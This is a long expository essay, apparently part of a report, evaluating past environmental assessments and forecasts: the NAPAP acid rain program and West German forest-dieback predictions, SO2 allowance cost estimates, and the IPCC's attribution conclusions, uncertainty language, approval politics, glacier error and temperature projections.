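The Americans had a point, since a single limit can't reflect how much more sensitive some lakes are than others. Europe later solved this problem with critical loads, which set a separate limit for each ecosystem, and did so without waiting for complete data.

President Reagan and members of Congress from states with high-sulphur coal opposed new controls, which they thought might cost $4 billion a year. But both sides could support research. Supporters of controls accepted it provided that opponents explained why each gap in knowledge mattered to policy, scientists could expect to narrow the gaps within five to ten years, and the research was actually funded. NAPAP's annual budget rose from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987. If spending stayed near that level until 1990, the program cost roughly half a billion dollars over the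 decade.

The funding produced good science. A national survey that began in 1984 replaced the hand-picked lakes with a statistical sample. It eventually led to an estimate that the country's sensitive regions had about 1,180 acidic lakes and that acid deposition was the main cause in three-quarters of them.

But the main report came too late. NAPAP published an interim assessment in late 1987, and Kulp was still expecting the final one when he wrote *Acid Rain* in the winter of 1990. By then the administration of George H. W. Bush had already sent Congress a bill, which became the Clean Air Act Amendments that November. Its main target was to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. According to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012), officials chose that number largely because they believed cuts beyond it would be much more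 expensive. They also wanted a number big enough to satisfy environmental groups and honour a campaign promise. They had no credible estimates of the benefits of different targets, which a ten-year assessment might have supplied.

NAPAP's individual studies may still have mattered, since its scientists published them throughout the decade. The programme later described the 1990 law as the culmination of research by NAPAP and others. But the chosen target did not depend on the final assessment.

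### The forests that did not die

The most famous forecast about acid rain came from the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich, not from NAPAP or the Convention. In 1980 Ulrich, who had run long experiments in the Solling hills of Germany, warned that sulphur was changing forest soils and releasing aluminium into them. The following year he told the news magazine Der Spiegel that the first great forests would die within five years and that "they can no longer be saved" (*Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series*, 1981). The Munich botanist Peter Schütt gave similar warnings. *Waldsterben 1.0 in den 1980er Jahren*, a history by the Bavarian campaign group BUND Naturschutz, traces the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, to a press trip the group organised with Schütt that year.

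Kandler's *Epidemiological Evaluation of the Development of Waldsterben in Germany* cites another dated forecast, that every spruce and fir on the permanent observation plots in Baden-Württemberg would be dead by 1990–1992. In 1983 a German forestry board expected that forest owners would have to fell an extra 10 million cubic metres of timber in 1984, about a fifth of the normal harvest.

The German authorities responded with annual surveys, in which inspectors visited plots on a four-kilometre grid and graded the trees by how much foliage they had lost. In 1985 the Convention started a European forest monitoring programme, which idw (2025), a German science news service, describes as a direct response to the pollution and the debate about dieback.

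In *The air pollution/forest decline connection*, Otto Kandler, a botanist who had long doubted the theory, compared the forecasts with the West German surveys of 1984 to 1992. Mortality had not risen, and trees had not moved steadily from light damage to heavy damage and death. The conifers, which had been forecast to die first, were in slightly better condition in the early 1990s than in the early 1980s, though the main hardwoods were in worse condition. Forests were also growing faster. In Baden-Württemberg the volume of timber, its annual growth and the harvest from public forests had all risen by almost 20% in twenty years.

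Spruces had thin crowns decades earlier too. One researcher examined about 2,000 spruces on postcards. Between 16 and 41% of the trees had clearly lost foliage on cards from before 1925, compared with 16 to 21% on cards from 1975 to 1985.

Cuts in emissions are unlikely to have saved the forests, so the forecasters probably do not deserve credit for a warning that worked. Ulrich's five-year forecast ran to 1986, only three years after West German power stations began removing sulphur from their smoke. In his theory, the damage came from acid that had built up in the soil over decades, which a few years of cleaner air could not have undone. In the industrial Rhine-Ruhr region, sulphur dioxide fell from more than 200 micrograms per cubic metre in the 1960s to about 30 by the late 1980s, so the supposed epidemic began while the air there was getting cleaner.

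Kandler goes further and doubts that air pollution contributed significantly to the thinning crowns. An analysis of 7,016 survey sites found no correlation between damage and air pollution, and the trees on acid soils had lost the least foliage. In one experiment, a plot of spruce treated with strongly acid rain for six years ended up with slightly better crowns than an untreated plot. This is good evidence against a general disease of the forests. But sulphur dioxide did kill conifers on the ridge of the Ore Mountains, between East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and damaged trees over several thousand square kilometres around it. Surveys that end in 1992 also cannot show what another thirty years of high emissions would have done to the soil. The cuts in emissions may have prevented slower damage, but they explain little of why the forecasts failed.

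There was already reason for caution in 1980. A large Norwegian research programme had just found that sulphur from abroad was acidifying lakes and killing fish, but it had found no significant evidence of harm to forests. A panel reviewing all the research would have had to weigh that result against Ulrich's, and would have struggled to justify predicting when the forests would die. Instead, the public heard the warnings from individual scientists and the press.

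The alarms about dying forests did change policy. Grennfelt and colleagues call them "often exaggerated" but think they helped bring about the 1985 protocol, and West Germany began to cut its emissions almost immediately. The Convention's members had not staked its reputation on the forecast, and their own surveys helped correct it. That probably helped the Convention keep its credibility when the forests survived.

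### What would a ton of sulphur cost?

Under the American law of 1990, the government gave power companies a fixed number of allowances, each permitting one ton of sulphur dioxide emissions, and let them trade the allowances or save them for later. In theory, the market price of an allowance should match the cost of removing the last and most expensive ton, so it gave economists an unusually clear test of their forecasts.

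Sulfur dioxide allowances sold for far less than expected. *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices* (Montero and Ellerman, 1998) reports that the first auction, in March 1993, cleared at $131, and that the price fell to just under $70 in early 1996. Advocates of new regulation began to say that the programme had cost a tenth or less of what experts had predicted, comparing forecasts of $1,000 to $2,000 a ton with prices of about $100. *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions* (Smith, Platt and Ellerman) showed that this was a mistake. The first estimates for the full programme ranged from $225 to $500 a ton, and companies were spending about $200 on average.

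*Cost Savings, Market Performance, and Economic Benefits* (Burtraw 1998) explains a second problem with the comparison. A 1990 study for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the cost of cutting the last ton at $579 to $760, in 1995 dollars, but that was for about 2010, after companies had used up the allowances they saved in the early years. An allowance bought in 1995 could be saved to avoid that cost fifteen years later, so its price should have been lower by the interest over that time, which takes off about two-thirds. The forecast therefore implied a price of roughly $190 to $250 in the mid-1990s, about twice the actual 1995–96 average of $105.

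Montero and Ellerman looked for the causes of the low allowance price by correcting the assumptions in a forecast from the electricity industry's research institute one by one. The institute had predicted $273, and with the corrections their model gave $106. Unexpectedly cheap low-sulphur coal from the western United States accounted for 60% of the drop. Another 27% came from investments that companies could not reverse. Because high prices had been forecast, some companies had installed scrubbers, machines that remove sulphur from smoke. Once the scrubbers were paid for, companies kept running them, which left more allowances for sale and pushed the price down further.

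The use of western coal should not have surprised forecasters so much, because Congress had freed railway companies to set their own rates by 1980 and the cost of transporting the coal to the Midwest had been falling for years. The law first regulated 263 generating units, and their emissions fell by almost 20% between 1985 and 1993, before its limits applied. Much of the forecasters' error came from overestimating how much pollution there was to remove, and less came from misjudging the cost of the machinery.

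The apparent size of the error also depends on the forecast chosen. NAPAP's *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress* (2005) compares an expected cost of $6 billion a year with an actual one of $1 to $2 billion. But that $6 billion is near the top of the range in the 1990 study for the EPA, which was $1.9 to $5.5 billion in slightly older dollars. Burtraw's comparison puts the cost at a little over half of what legislators had reason to expect.

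Overstated harm to forests sped up action in West Germany, while overstated costs helped delay American controls through the 1980s. People could see in 1986 that the forests were still standing, but the cost estimates went untested until Congress passed the law.

### One late report or many early ones

NAPAP's design does not fully explain the American delay. Reagan and his allies chose research because they did not want controls, and they would have opposed controls even if the assessment had been finished in 1985. Europe was also slow, taking fifteen years to get from the Convention to the Oslo protocol. By 2015 the United States and Canada had also cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by about 80% from 1980 levels. Europe's advantage was that its governments could act on each result as it came, starting with a crude cut in 1985 and replacing it once they had critical loads. American legislators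 had to set a permanent cap in 1990 without NAPAP's main findings, and that was their only chance to use them.

Being able to revise mattered because both sides had misjudged the main benefit. Schmalensee and Stavins cite studies from the time of the law that estimated its benefits as roughly equal to its costs. More recent estimates put the benefits at $59 to $116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5 to $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefits come from people breathing fewer fine sulphate particles. The law was meant to protect lakes and forests, but they have gained much less because they recover slowly. The Europeans based their 1999 protocol almost entirely on damage to ecosystems. As the evidence on health grew, they changed the purpose of the process, and in 2012 they added fine particles to the protocol.

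The United States also had repeated assessments after 1990. Congress told NAPAP to report every four years, and in 2005 NAPAP reported that the law's cuts were too small for sensitive lakes and forests to recover. But the law did not let the EPA tighten the cap in response to new evidence, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten their limits on CFCs. The EPA tried to tighten the cap under another part of the Clean Air Act, but a federal court ruled against the attempt in 2008. The EPA's replacement rules left little room for trading between states, and at the 2012 auction an allowance to emit a ton of sulphur dioxide sold for 56 cents.

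## How the IPCC came to say that humans are warming the planet

Sulphur from power stations acidified lakes, and it also formed particles that reflect sunlight and cool the ground below. In the early 1990s climate scientists realised that the planet had warmed less than their models implied partly because the models left out these particles. Including them helped the IPCC take the first step in its best-known series of judgements. In 1990 it could not say whether people had begun to warm the planet, and by 2021 it called their influence unequivocal.

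| Report | What the IPCC concluded about the cause | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming could be natural, and certainty was unlikely for a decade or more | none |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" | none |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the past 50 years' warming | likely (66–90%) |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | very likely (over 90%) |
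| 2013 | Human influence was the dominant cause of the warming since the mid-20th century | extremely likely (at least 95%) |
| 2021 | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | "unequivocal", stated as fact |

### What moved each step

In 1990 the IPCC put the past century's warming at 0.3 to 0.6°C. Greenhouse gases could have caused that much, but so could natural variation. The IPCC's chapter on this question, *Detection of the Greenhouse Effect in the Observations*, stressed that failing to detect the effect yet did not make the theory wrong. It forecast that if detection took another half a degree of warming, it would come by 2002 with fast warming and in 2047 with slow warming.

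That was a good temperature forecast. Reason's *Climate Sensitivity*, a sceptical article, uses measured warming rates of 0.13 to 0.16°C per decade, and at those rates the extra half degree would have arrived in the 2020s, near the middle of the range. The IPCC reached its conclusion long before then because researchers had found a better test than the amount of warming.

The new test was to calculate the pattern, or fingerprint, that each cause should produce and measure how closely observations matched it. A brighter sun would warm the whole atmosphere. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere above it, and sulphate particles reduce warming mostly over and near industrial regions. By 1995 several groups had found that observations increasingly matched the pattern expected from human emissions, and that natural variation in the models rarely produced anything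 like this trend.

The evidence was still limited. One prominent study used weather-balloon records from 1963 to 1987, and critics Patrick Michaels and Paul Knappenberger pointed out that those years began cool and ended warm. The trend in part of the atmosphere was weaker in a longer record. The IPCC's phrase "the balance of evidence suggests" was about as strong a claim as the studies could support.

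By 2001 modellers had better estimates of changes in the sun and of the dust from volcanoes. Their models could reproduce the warming since 1950 only when they included human causes as well as these natural ones. This let the IPCC say how much of the warming was human, and not only whether any of it was. But satellites had measured much less warming in the lower atmosphere than thermometers had at the surface. Over the next five years researchers traced most of the gap to errors in processing the satellite and balloon data, such as failing to allow properly for the satellites' drifting orbits. They also found the pattern expected from human causes in the warming of the oceans and of every continent except Antarctica. In 2007 the IPCC raised its judgment that human greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century from "likely" to "very likely".

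In 2013 the IPCC estimated that greenhouse gases had caused 0.5 to 1.3°C of warming between 1951 and 2010, and that natural causes had added or removed at most 0.1°C. The measured warming was about 0.65°C. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that people had caused 1.07°C of warming since the late 19th century, compared with a measured 1.06°C.

The table makes the rise in the IPCC's confidence look smoother than it was, because the claim itself changed. In 2001 and 2007 the IPCC was judging greenhouse gases alone. In 2013 it gave "extremely likely" to all human influences together, which is easier to be sure of because nobody has to work out how much warming sulphate particles have hidden. For greenhouse gases alone, it stayed at "very likely" in 2013, as in 2007. In 2021 the headline claim was that people have warmed the planet, which is weaker than saying they caused most of the warming. The IPCC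 estimated the size of their share separately.

The IPCC has never had to take back any of the six conclusions, but it did retreat on some related claims. In 2007 it reported that droughts had probably become more widespread since the 1970s and that people had more likely than not contributed. In 2013 it judged that its earlier conclusion about a global trend in drought had probably been overstated. It also lowered its confidence that people had already made tropical cyclones stronger. These retreats count in the IPCC's favour, because a panel that follows the evidence will sometimes have to lower its confidence.

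The IPCC's steady rise in confidence doesn't show whether it was too slow on the main claim, because a well-calibrated panel's confidence should rise in the same way for about two-thirds of the claims it first puts at 66%. Saying that people caused "most" of the warming is better evidence of caution. By the 2021 estimate people caused practically all of it, so for twelve years the IPCC's claim was true but fell well short of the best estimate.

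### Two scales

Until 2001 the IPCC had no common vocabulary for uncertainty. That year it adopted a scale that ties words to probabilities, from "exceptionally unlikely" (under 1%) through "about as likely as not" (33 to 66%) to "virtually certain" (over 99%). "Likely" at first meant between 66 and 90%, but the IPCC dropped the upper limit in its 2007 report, where the word meant any probability above 66%.

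Authors also rate their confidence in a finding on a second scale, which has five levels from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is, how good it is and how well it agrees. *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, from Canada in Changing Climate, describes the relation between evidence, agreement and confidence as flexible, with "fuzzy boundaries" between the levels. Confidence is separate from probability. A person can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, while a geologist might have low confidence in a 10% estimate for an earthquake because it rests on one disputed study.

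Before 2010 the IPCC defined confidence in numbers too, with "high confidence" meaning about eight chances in ten, which made the confidence and probability scales hard to tell apart. The IPCC has since dropped those numbers, but the probabilities still cause some confusion because authors use the same word for two different kinds. Some come from a classical confidence interval, which describes how often a method would capture the true value if researchers could repeat it many times. Others come from a Bayesian calculation, which gives the probability of the claim itself, given the data.

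The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The answers varied widely and often fell outside the IPCC's ranges, even when the volunteers had the official key in front of them. On average, they took "very likely", which the IPCC defined as over 90%, to mean 62%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). The typical reader in 2007 therefore thought the IPCC was less sure than it had meant to sound in 2001, when it said only "likely".

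In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. They again found that people took the probabilities to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Half the participants saw only the words, and 27% of them understood the IPCC's meaning. The other half also saw the numbers in brackets, and 40% of them understood it, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma.

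The test itself may explain some of readers' tendency to answer towards the middle, because when the right answer is above 90%, nearly every careless answer will be too low. But carelessness does not explain why printing the numbers helped, or why readers' interpretations in an earlier experiment also varied with their politics and their views about climate change. Printing the numbers takes little effort, though most people in the group that saw them still got the meaning wrong.

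Budescu (2016) later proposed that the IPCC let authors print a narrower range when the evidence allows it, such as "likely (65–75%)". The 2021 report still relied mainly on words, with a key in a footnote.

### Does the wording lean cautious?

*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) based its finding of middling confidence on the IPCC's 2013 physical-science volume. A second study, described in the University of Waterloo's *Language about climate change differs between proponents and skeptics*, reached a similar view by comparing the style of an IPCC report with that of a report by a rival group of sceptics, the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change. The sceptics wrote more assertively. Medimorec, one of the researchers, suggested that the charged politics had made climate scientists careful about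 their words.

Both studies measured tone, and the sceptics' confidence was misplaced. Checking whether the claims later held up is a better test. In the examples here, the IPCC understated the human share of warming and overstated the trend in drought. Some climate scientists also think that it understates harm, a criticism based mostly on its record on sea level.

### Madrid and the adjective

The lead authors draft the Summary for Policymakers, and then government delegates go through it with them in a plenary meeting, where every sentence needs consensus. The meeting can last a week and often runs through the final night. Delegates can ask for new wording, but the scientists can refuse anything that the underlying chapters don't support. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, without approving them line by line.

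Delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid in November 1995 to approve the summary on the physical science. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both oil exporters, opposed the statement on human influence. The scientists had proposed an "appreciable" human influence, and after long argument the delegates settled on "discernible", which means only that the influence can be detected. An earlier draft had described a pattern of response to human activities as "identifiable" in the climate record. The approval process therefore weakened the claim slightly, if at all.

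Critics then made the opposite charge. After Madrid, Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the chapter on attribution, revised it to address governments' comments and match the approved summary. Among other things, he removed a closing section and a sentence stating that none of the studies had clearly attributed the changes to greenhouse gases. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby, circulated similar charges.

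The IPCC's officers replied that its rules allowed the changes and that they had asked Santer to make them. The published chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. Seitz was wrong about the science, since all the later reports have strengthened the conclusion. But the critics had noticed a weakness in the procedure. An author had edited the chapter after governments had settled the summary, while most readers would expect the summary to follow from the chapter. The rules still allow changes for consistency. In 1999 the IPCC added review editors, who check that authors have dealt properly with reviewers' comments.

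### Berlin and the missing figures

The best evidence that government approval distorts IPCC summaries comes from Berlin in April 2014, when governments considered the summary on ways to limit climate change. The draft had figures showing how emissions had grown in countries grouped by income. Emissions had risen fastest in upper-middle-income countries, which include China.

Several developing countries objected. The 1992 climate convention had set a fixed list of industrialised countries that had to act first. Negotiators were due to agree a new deal in Paris the next year, and a chart that grouped countries by present income could be used to argue for adding some developing countries to the list. The scientists disagreed about how neutral the grouping was. Carbon Brief's *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* notes that differences in emissions depend on efficiency policies,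 for example, as well as income. With time running out, the delegates could not agree, and the material was cut from the summary.

Robert Stavins, the economist who had studied sulphur allowances, helped lead the chapter on international cooperation. He complained that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the text summarising it, because any sentence that made even one government uncomfortable had to be cut. He suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers rather than *for* them. The income figures remained in the longer technical summary and the chapters, which few ministers would read.

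Governments have also disputed findings in the natural sciences. In Brussels in 2007, China and Saudi Arabia objected to attaching "very high confidence" to the finding that climate change was already affecting many natural systems. Several scientists protested, but the approved headline carried no confidence rating. Stories like this get told because they are dramatic, so a systematic comparison is more useful. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016) compared drafts with approved summaries and found that government review and approval made the summaries 17 to 53% longer, mostly through attempts to clarify.

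On this evidence, governments rarely manage to insert a false statement, because the authors can refuse it. They can delete true statements, mostly ones that bear on which countries should cut emissions or pay. A reader can trust what a Summary for Policymakers contains, but the absence of a topic does not mean that scientists have nothing to report on it. Aberystwyth University's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* (2024), by a researcher who has studied the panel for 15 years, reports that negotiations have removed whole sections and caused open conflict between scientists and delegates.

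Defenders of line-by-line approval argue that it binds governments to the findings. A minister who wants to dispute a sentence has to explain why the ministry's own delegate agreed to it. Bill Hare, who runs the research group Climate Analytics, says that in the first global stocktake of climate action, in 2023, IPCC authors could use their reports to resist governments' arguments and establish that governments' pledges fell far short. The scrutiny also catches mistakes, because somebody in the hall has a motive to attack every sentence.

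Approving a summary binds governments to it only loosely, though. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

### Glaciers gone by 2035

The IPCC's most embarrassing error was in a chapter that delegates had not gone through line by line. In the Asia chapter of its 2007 volume on impacts, the IPCC wrote that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 or sooner if warming continued at its current rate. Many of these glaciers are over a hundred metres thick and thin by less than a metre a year, so they could not melt that soon.

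The date came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which had found it in a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*. That article relied on remarks by an Indian glaciologist, Syed Hasnain, rather than a published study. The IPCC passage also had the glaciers shrinking from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres, though the Himalayas have only about 33,000. Those figures match a 1996 report by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov, which covered all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the year as 2350, so somebody may have swapped the digits to get 2035.

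Several people could have kept the claim out of the report. Under the IPCC's rules, authors were supposed to check unpublished and non-scientific sources with special care. At least one reviewer questioned the claim during drafting, and the Japanese government asked how certain it was, but the authors left the date in. They also used the IPCC's standard terms for likelihood, which made a remark to a journalist look like a calculated probability. The physical-science volume, whose authors included glacier specialists, contained no such claim.

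In late 2009 an Indian government paper disputed the IPCC's warning about the glaciers, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010, more than two years after publication, the IPCC admitted that its date for the glaciers' disappearance was wrong. The date had not appeared in the Summary for Policymakers or the synthesis report, and the error did not affect the evidence that people are warming the planet. But the dispute came within weeks of the theft of emails from a British climate research unit, and opponents used both to attack the IPCC's work as a whole.

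The UN Secretary-General and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of the world's science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its committee reported in August 2010 that the process had been successful overall but needed reform. It recommended giving review editors the authority to make authors respond to comments, and having authors label sources that had not passed peer review. It also recommended limiting the chair to one assessment, creating an executive committee to act between plenary meetings, adopting a policy on conflicts of interest and finding a quicker way to correct mistakes. It said authors should give a numerical probability only when they had enough evidence for one.

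Within about a year the IPCC had adopted most of these recommendations. It set up the executive committee and the conflict-of-interest policy, wrote a procedure for handling alleged errors, and issued new guidance that took the numbers out of the confidence scale. It declined to appoint an executive director and chose no outsiders for the committee. The rule on the chair's term did not apply to Pachauri, who stayed until 2015. Nobody has found a similar error in the main reports since the reforms. But reviewers had caught the 2035 claim before publication, and the new rules, like the old ones, depend on authors listening to reviewers.

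The IPCC is supposed to review its procedures every five years. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, delegates meeting in Bangkok in March 2026 broadly agreed that the rules were working. But suggestions for small changes led to calls for a comprehensive review with no deadline, and the panel postponed the question.

### From reports to treaties

Governments opened talks on a climate treaty within months of the first report and signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in June 1992. They promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, although the IPCC could not yet detect any interference. As with CFCs, they acted on a well-understood mechanism before anyone had measured its effect. But they promised much less than they had on CFCs, because the convention set no binding limits on emissions.

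The 1995 report came out two years before the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries. The 2013–14 reports are more closely connected to the Paris Agreement of 2015. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the IPCC's current troubles notes that people credit those reports with informing the goal of keeping warming "well below 2C". Small island states, which had campaigned for a 1.5°C limit for years, also influenced the agreement. Governments then asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, which helped persuade many of them to set net-zero emissions targets. The Paris Agreement requires governments to use the "best available science" when they take stock of their progress every five years.

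The reports have clearly shaped goals and agendas, but it is much harder to show that they have reduced emissions. Between 1990 and the mid-2020s, the IPCC went from being uncertain whether humans were warming the planet to calling it "unequivocal". Over the same period, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew from about 23 billion tonnes to about 38 billion. Emissions might have grown more without the reports, but greater certainty about the cause did not by itself lead to more effort to cut them.

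### The fight over the calendar

The stocktakes gave the IPCC's reports a place in the treaty and gave governments a reason to fight about when the reports come out. The second stocktake ends at a conference in November 2028. In the first six assessment rounds, governments took 7 to 23 months to agree on when to release the three main reports. In the seventh, they still had not agreed by December 2026, after more than 40 months.

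Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028, according to Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. Delegates at Addis Ababa in October narrowed the choices to four. Bomzan (2026) describes them in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for Third World Network, a group that follows the talks on behalf of developing countries. All four would release the physical-science report by May 2028. They differ on when to release the reports about impacts and about cutting emissions, with dates between July 2028 and July 2029. As in Berlin, the dispute is over the volumes that bear most directly on what governments should do. No government is trying to delay the report on whether people are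 warming the planet.

Some people who argue for a slower schedule do so in good faith. Kenya's representative to the IPCC, Patricia Nying'uro, argues that researchers in developing countries need more time to publish work that IPCC authors can assess. Small ministries also struggle to review long drafts that overlap. Supporters of the 2028 date reply that the schedule is no tighter than in earlier rounds, and that overlapping reviews were intended to let experts compare drafts. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there is "clearly" obstruction but that some of the comments on inclusion are legitimate.

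Both sides can cite the way the meetings are run to support their case. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after most difficult meeting in China* reports that the 2025 session in Hangzhou ran more than 30 hours over and that many small delegations had to leave before the final decisions. When the talks resumed online in December 2026, more than 30 African countries warned of poor connections and awkward hours. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten managed to take part.

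The panel decides by consensus, so any determined group of governments can block a schedule. Jim Skea, its chair, said in a 2024 interview with allAfrica that "the countries are the IPCC". A government that cannot change a finding can still try to delay it until it is too late to matter, without disputing any science.

The deadlock has spread to the budget, because each timetable implies different costs and some countries objected to budgets that seemed to favour one timetable. The IPCC runs on about $9 million a year in voluntary contributions. Its trust fund has shrunk by about 30% in recent years, partly because American money stopped, according to e-mc2.gr's *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. Without an approved budget, the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has. Governments passed a budget in December that Skea called a "severe compromise",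 and it covers only part of what the IPCC needs for 2027. Carbon Brief reported that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical-science group, told *Le Figaro* that the IPCC's cheerful press release was "misleading", since the work could go on only "under very difficult conditions".

The American withdrawal is a more direct form of pressure. CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* reports that the United States had already pulled its delegation out of the Hangzhou meeting days before it began. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) contains President Trump's order of 7 January 2026, which told agencies to stop participating in and funding the IPCC, IPBES and the 1992 convention. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) gives as the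 reason that the 66 bodies on the list work against American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. Neither document disputes a finding of the IPCC, and American delegates had approved the word "unequivocal" less than five years earlier.

About 50 Americans were still working on the reports as authors and reviewers, according to e-mc2.gr, and drafting has continued throughout the dispute. Skea said in April that the science had not been delayed. He added that the proposed timetables would begin to diverge during 2027, when authors need fixed dates for meetings and reviews.

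## The IPCC's projections of global temperature

Besides knowing that people have warmed the planet, governments need projections of how much more warming to plan for. Scientists have published such projections since 1970, and many can now be checked against what happened. The quantity projected most often is the Earth's average surface temperature, which is also one of the best-measured quantities in climate science.

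### Seventeen projections

The most thorough check is *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020), which covers 17 projections. Fourteen come from eleven papers, found by searching for work from before the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and future concentrations of carbon dioxide. The other three are the main projections from the IPCC's reports of 1990, 1995 and 2001. The paper compares each projection with five records of measured temperature, from the year of publication to 2017 or to the year the projection ended (2000 for the earliest).

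Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with measured warming, given the uncertainty in both. Four showed too much warming and three too little.

To separate errors in the models from errors in the assumed greenhouse gases, Hausfather and colleagues also compared how much warming each model gave for each unit of radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. Their formula was:

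Implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, so the result is the warming, in degrees, that accompanies a doubling while the oceans are still warming in response. They counted only forcing from human activities, because a volcanic eruption changes the energy balance too abruptly for temperature to keep pace. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

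One of the three failures was a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell that got the temperature almost exactly right. Gavin Schmidt, a member of the team, explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that Mitchell's model was too sensitive and his forcing too low, so the errors cancelled out. A 1971 model by Rasool and Schneider projected too little warming because it left out some of the physics, as Schneider noted four years later. The third was a 1988 scenario by the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues, in which forcing stops growing after 2000. The formula works badly for that scenario because it assumes that warming keeps in step with forcing.

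Matching is a lenient standard, however. Hansen and colleagues' middle scenario projected 54% more warming than occurred, partly because its forcing grew 27% too fast. The model's response to forcing was also about a fifth too strong, yet it still counted as a match.

The economist Ross McKitrick (2020) argues that fitting temperature to forcing can make an estimate of the response look much more precise than it is, because a rise in forcing carries forward into every later year, whereas temperature keeps returning to a trend line. When he used year-to-year changes instead, the uncertainty ranges for the implied response became wide enough to include zero. He acknowledges that this method discards much of the information in the data, so the result does not show that the models were wrong. But it does suggest that 20 or 30 years of temperatures cannot test a model's sensitivity very precisely.

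### The 1990 report, worked through

The IPCC's 1990 *Policymakers Summary* projected that if governments did little to limit emissions, the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade over the next century, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C, and by about 1°C by 2025. Under three scenarios with increasingly strict controls, it projected warming of between little more than 0.1°C and about 0.2°C per decade.

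Measured warming was about 0.2°C per decade. McKitrick calculates 0.20°C from 1988 to 2017 and 0.19°C from 1995 to 2017. The headline projection was therefore about 50% too high.

The projected forcing was too high by a similar proportion. Hausfather and colleagues found that forcing grew by 0.61 watts per square metre per decade in the 1990 projection and by 0.39 in reality. The projection had 0.49°C of warming per watt per square metre, close to the real figure of 0.51°C. These ratios imply warming of 1.8°C and 1.9°C per doubling of CO2. With the forcing that occurred, the IPCC's model would have given about 0.19°C of warming per decade, so practically all of the overshoot came from the forcing rather than from how the model turned forcing into temperature.

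The result holds under some changes in the numbers. The 0.3°C per decade is an average over a century, and the projected warming for 1990 to 2030 was slightly slower, at 1.1°C in 40 years. Using that rate lowers the implied response to 1.7°C, which makes the model a little too insensitive. McKitrick preferred figures that remove the effects of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the early years and so steepened the later trend. With those figures, the measured rate since 1988 falls to 0.15°C per decade, and the 1990 model's response is roughly a fifth too strong.

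The IPCC's forcing projections depended on what people would emit and on how much of it would stay in the air, and the IPCC seems to have misjudged the second as well as the first. In a guest post on the blog of Judith Curry, a climate scientist and frequent critic of the IPCC, Zaragoza Comendador (2020) calculated that carbon dioxide emissions from 1991 to 2018 were probably higher than in the IPCC's high-emission path. The concentration still rose by less than projected, because the IPCC had in effect assumed that about 61% of the emissions would stay in the air, compared with its own estimate of 48% for the 1980s. The methane projection was further off, with a rise five or six times as large as the real one, although the IPCC had assumed only modest growth in emissions.

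The IPCC overestimated forcing from 1990 to 2017 by 0.59 watts per square metre. Zaragoza Comendador attributes about 0.19 of this to CFCs and similar gases, which countries cut much faster under the Montreal Protocol than the IPCC had assumed. The IPCC also left out ozone in the lower atmosphere, which made the total overestimate 0.07 watts smaller. That leaves an overestimate of 0.45 to 0.5 watts for carbon dioxide and methane. On these figures, a little under a third of the overestimate came from assumed emissions, and most of the rest from assumptions about how long the gases would stay in the air.

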